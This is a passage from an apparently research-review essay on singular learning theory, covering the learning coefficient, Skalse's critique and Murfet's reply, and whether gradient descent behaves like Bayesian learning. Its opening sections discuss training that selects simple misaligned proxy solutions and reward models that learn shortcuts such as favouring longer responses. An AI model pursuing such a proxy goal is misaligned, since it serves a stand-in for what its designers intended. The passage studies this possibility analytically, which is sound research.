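Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this tradeoff to argue that the posterior can put more weight on a simple misaligned solution than on a complex aligned one. They imagine designers who supply a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together determine a single best behavior. The aligned solution is then the unique minimum of the population loss, and with enough data the posterior will concentrate on it. But so many rules and edge cases allow shortcuts that are simpler and almost as accurate, and with limited data the posterior may concentrate on one of those instead. They add that pruning and quantization, which shrink a trained network to reduce the compute it needs, also sacrifice performance for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

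Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to reward models, which learn from human preferences and then supply the reward for training another system. A rule such as "longer responses are better" may fit the preference data nearly as well as a real understanding of quality, and it may be simpler.

The grid of Elliott and colleagues is a small example. The corner-seeking policy, which they describe as misaligned, earns less reward than the cheese-seeking one and has a lower estimated coefficient. Neither paper measures $\delta\lambda$ for a system meant to follow a long specification, so for such systems the argument establishes only a possibility. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the in-context regression experiments as evidence that gradient descent behaves this way. In those experiments, transformers approached a simpler solution before a more accurate one, but the simpler solution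 was the one that worked on new tasks.

Training can select a misaligned solution even when it has a higher loss than the intended one. Enough data of the same kind will rule that solution out, and the designers might notice its errors in training. In the maze where the cheese is always in the corner, both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the one with the lower $\lambda$. If that is the proxy goal, the designers need new kinds of training input.

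### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and on which function each parameter setting produces, and Skalse objects that the theory abstracts away from both. Its theorems also concern the limit of infinite data, where classical statistics already explains good generalization, while the puzzle is why networks generalize from relatively little data.

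Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of up to degree 4. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of $x$ is a product of two parameters, and so on up to the coefficient of $x^4$, which is a product of five. The constant 1 and the function $x^4$ both fit the only data point, $y = 1$ at $x = 1$. Skalse argues that the more complicated solution, $x^4$, has the lower $\lambda$, because more changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged.

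The example doesn't quite work. A loss below $\varepsilon$ confines the constant term to an interval of width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, whatever the other 14 parameters are, so $\lambda = 1/2$ at every solution. If the training inputs included five or more different points, they would determine all five coefficients of the polynomial. Each would add 1/2 to $\lambda$, whether or not it is zero, so $\lambda$ would be 5/2 for every polynomial. The one-parameter model of Lau and colleagues is a better example because in it a random lookup table has a lower $\lambda$ than the identity function.

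The polynomial learner supports Skalse's view that the prior matters. If each parameter has a standard normal prior, a product of five parameters has an absolute value below 0.1 about 60% of the time, compared with 8% for a single parameter. This learner therefore tends to give $x^4$ a small coefficient for reasons unrelated to $\lambda$.

Murfet replied in the comments that $\lambda$ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model. It doesn't measure a function's complexity in absolute terms, so a model in which $\lambda$ and complexity disagree doesn't contradict the theory. Murfet also separated the question of how models with so many parameters can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. In Murfet's view, the theory comes close to answering the first question but is far from answering the second,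 though it reduces the second to asking why networks trained on natural data have low loss, low $\lambda$ and low singular fluctuation, a related quantity.

Skalse accepted this reduction as nontrivial and said that Murfet's account of the second question was exactly the criticism. Skalse also thinks that $\lambda$ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. Little disagreement remains about the mathematics. But even a complete answer to Murfet's second question would cover only errors on the training distribution, because the formula for generalization error describes only those errors.

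Skalse's own explanation, which bears more directly on new inputs, is that random parameter settings produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like sampling at random from the settings that fit the data. The probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest description. A description 100 bits longer lowers a function's log probability by about 69 nats at any $n$, about as much as 10 constraints do at a million examples. Since the description covers the function's values on all inputs, complicated behavior on new inputs would also make the function less likely.

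One reply in the thread derives part of this by showing that no complicated function can have a high prior probability if the rule that turns parameters into functions has a short description. But this is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that simple functions are likely, and polynomial models satisfy it too. The number of possible descriptions also about doubles with each extra bit of length, so complicated functions could be likely as a group even if each one is unlikely.

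### Measured values and the limit

The coefficient is defined in the limit of vanishing loss but is always measured at nonzero loss. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that this difference can be very large for real networks. The theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the number of examples, $n$, goes to infinity. In the worst case, the $n$ needed for its predictions to apply grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

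The post also points out that exact degeneracy is fragile. In the earlier example with loss $c^2 w^2 + w^4$, even a tiny nonzero $c$ raises $\lambda$ from 1/4 to 1/2. Small imperfections in how a network represents its solution could have the same effect throughout the network. The true $\lambda$ might then be close to that of a model with no interesting degeneracy, and measurements at realistic scales would reflect something other than the true $\lambda$.

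One of the post's examples is modular addition. According to an analysis that experiments confirmed, each neuron's weights in a wide network behave like a random draw from a fixed distribution. The leading term of the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron. This amount is given by a numerical integral and need not be rational, whereas $\lambda$ always is.

Another example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The theory gives a clear prediction when some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks, most singular values fall off gradually, with the $i$-th roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the thousandth is 6% of the first, so there is no clear gap. According to the post, treating the small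 singular values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

A reply to Skalse's post treats the usefulness of the limit as an empirical question. It reports that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well in small models with relatively few examples, but leaves open whether the formula will work as well for large language models. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, accepts that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network, and uses this to explain why the posterior can jump from one region of parameters to another as $n$ grows.

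The volume at a loss of about $1/n$ is arguably more relevant than the limit for predicting what a learner selects from $n$ examples. The objection is therefore mainly a reason not to treat an estimate as an exact count of constraints. Measuring at that scale still can't detect a block that stays off in training, because such a block has no effect on the loss at any scale.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

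All these comparisons describe a Bayesian learner, and researchers disagree about how closely gradient descent resembles one. Skalse thinks they are similar enough that the difference isn't a serious objection to the theory. Another commenter thinks the difference matters much more than many people realize, because networks that could learn modular addition sometimes memorize instead. Skalse replied that memorization has some posterior weight, so it should happen occasionally.

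Lakkapragada's experiment favors the commenter's view. In it, 332 of 500 networks had not grokked by the end of training. With about 1,120 training pairs, a generalizing solution whose coefficient was just 10 lower than a memorizing solution's would be about $10^{30}$ times as likely, apart from constants. If memorizing solutions do have the higher coefficient, a learner that had settled into the posterior would almost never memorize.

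It is also unclear what should correspond to $n$ during training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suppose that more training steps act like more examples, and Elliott and colleagues count all the episodes seen so far. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* does not equate sample size with training time, because grokking takes place on a fixed dataset. It uses $\lambda$ to rank the solutions and treats the timing of the switch between them as a matter of gradient descent dynamics. The argument about a simple misaligned solution with higher loss depends on what $n$ corresponds to, because it predicts a switch at a particular $n$.

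Several papers try to connect gradient descent to Bayesian learning. Levine cites work that derives gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. This doesn't by itself imply that gradient descent weighs solutions by $\lambda$, since an approximation may lose information about volume. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which $\lambda$ affects how easily the weights move. They find that gradient descent settles locally into a modified Bayesian posterior that gives more weight to places gradient descent can easily reach. Their derivation assumes large batches and a nearly constant $\lambda$ within the region, so it doesn't explain how training selects between regions with different coefficients.

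Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how training selects among solutions with equal loss. The paper considers gradient descent that starts from a zero-loss solution, with random noise of equal strength added in every direction, in the limit of a small learning rate. Graziani's two-weight network, whose loss is $w_1^4 w_2^2$ up to a constant factor, is a suitable example. Its zero-loss solutions form two lines, and away from the point where they cross, $\lambda$ is 1/4 on the line $w_1 = 0$ and 1/2 on the line $w_2 = 0$.

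Along the line $w_2 = 0$, the range of $w_2$ that keeps the loss low is proportional to $1/w_1^2$, so it widens toward the crossing. Noise therefore produces an average drift of $2/|w_1|$ toward the crossing. Larsson's calculation suggests that parameters starting on this line reach the crossing and then stay on the line with the lower $\lambda$. By the same reasoning, noise should push the table solution in the rule-and-table model toward the rule, because closing the gate widens the range of values each table entry can take while the loss stays low.

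This is the most direct support so far for the idea that noisy training favors a lower $\lambda$ at equal loss. But Larsson doesn't prove that the process converges to the proposed limit, and the method requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. The method also uses the loss on a fixed sample, whereas Watanabe's theory uses the population loss. Even in this model, the parameters can reach a lower $\lambda$ only if a continuous path of zero-loss solutions leads there.

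The assumption of equal noise in every direction is especially important for behavior on new inputs. In the linear model, Larsson's noise would make $b$ drift at random, and the answers to new inputs would change with it. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes only from differences between training examples, so $b$ keeps its initial value.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would change this. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, $b$ shrinks by 0.1% per step, and after 10,000 steps less than 0.01% of its initial value remains. The weights of a silent block would shrink this way too, whether its effect on new inputs was simple or complex.
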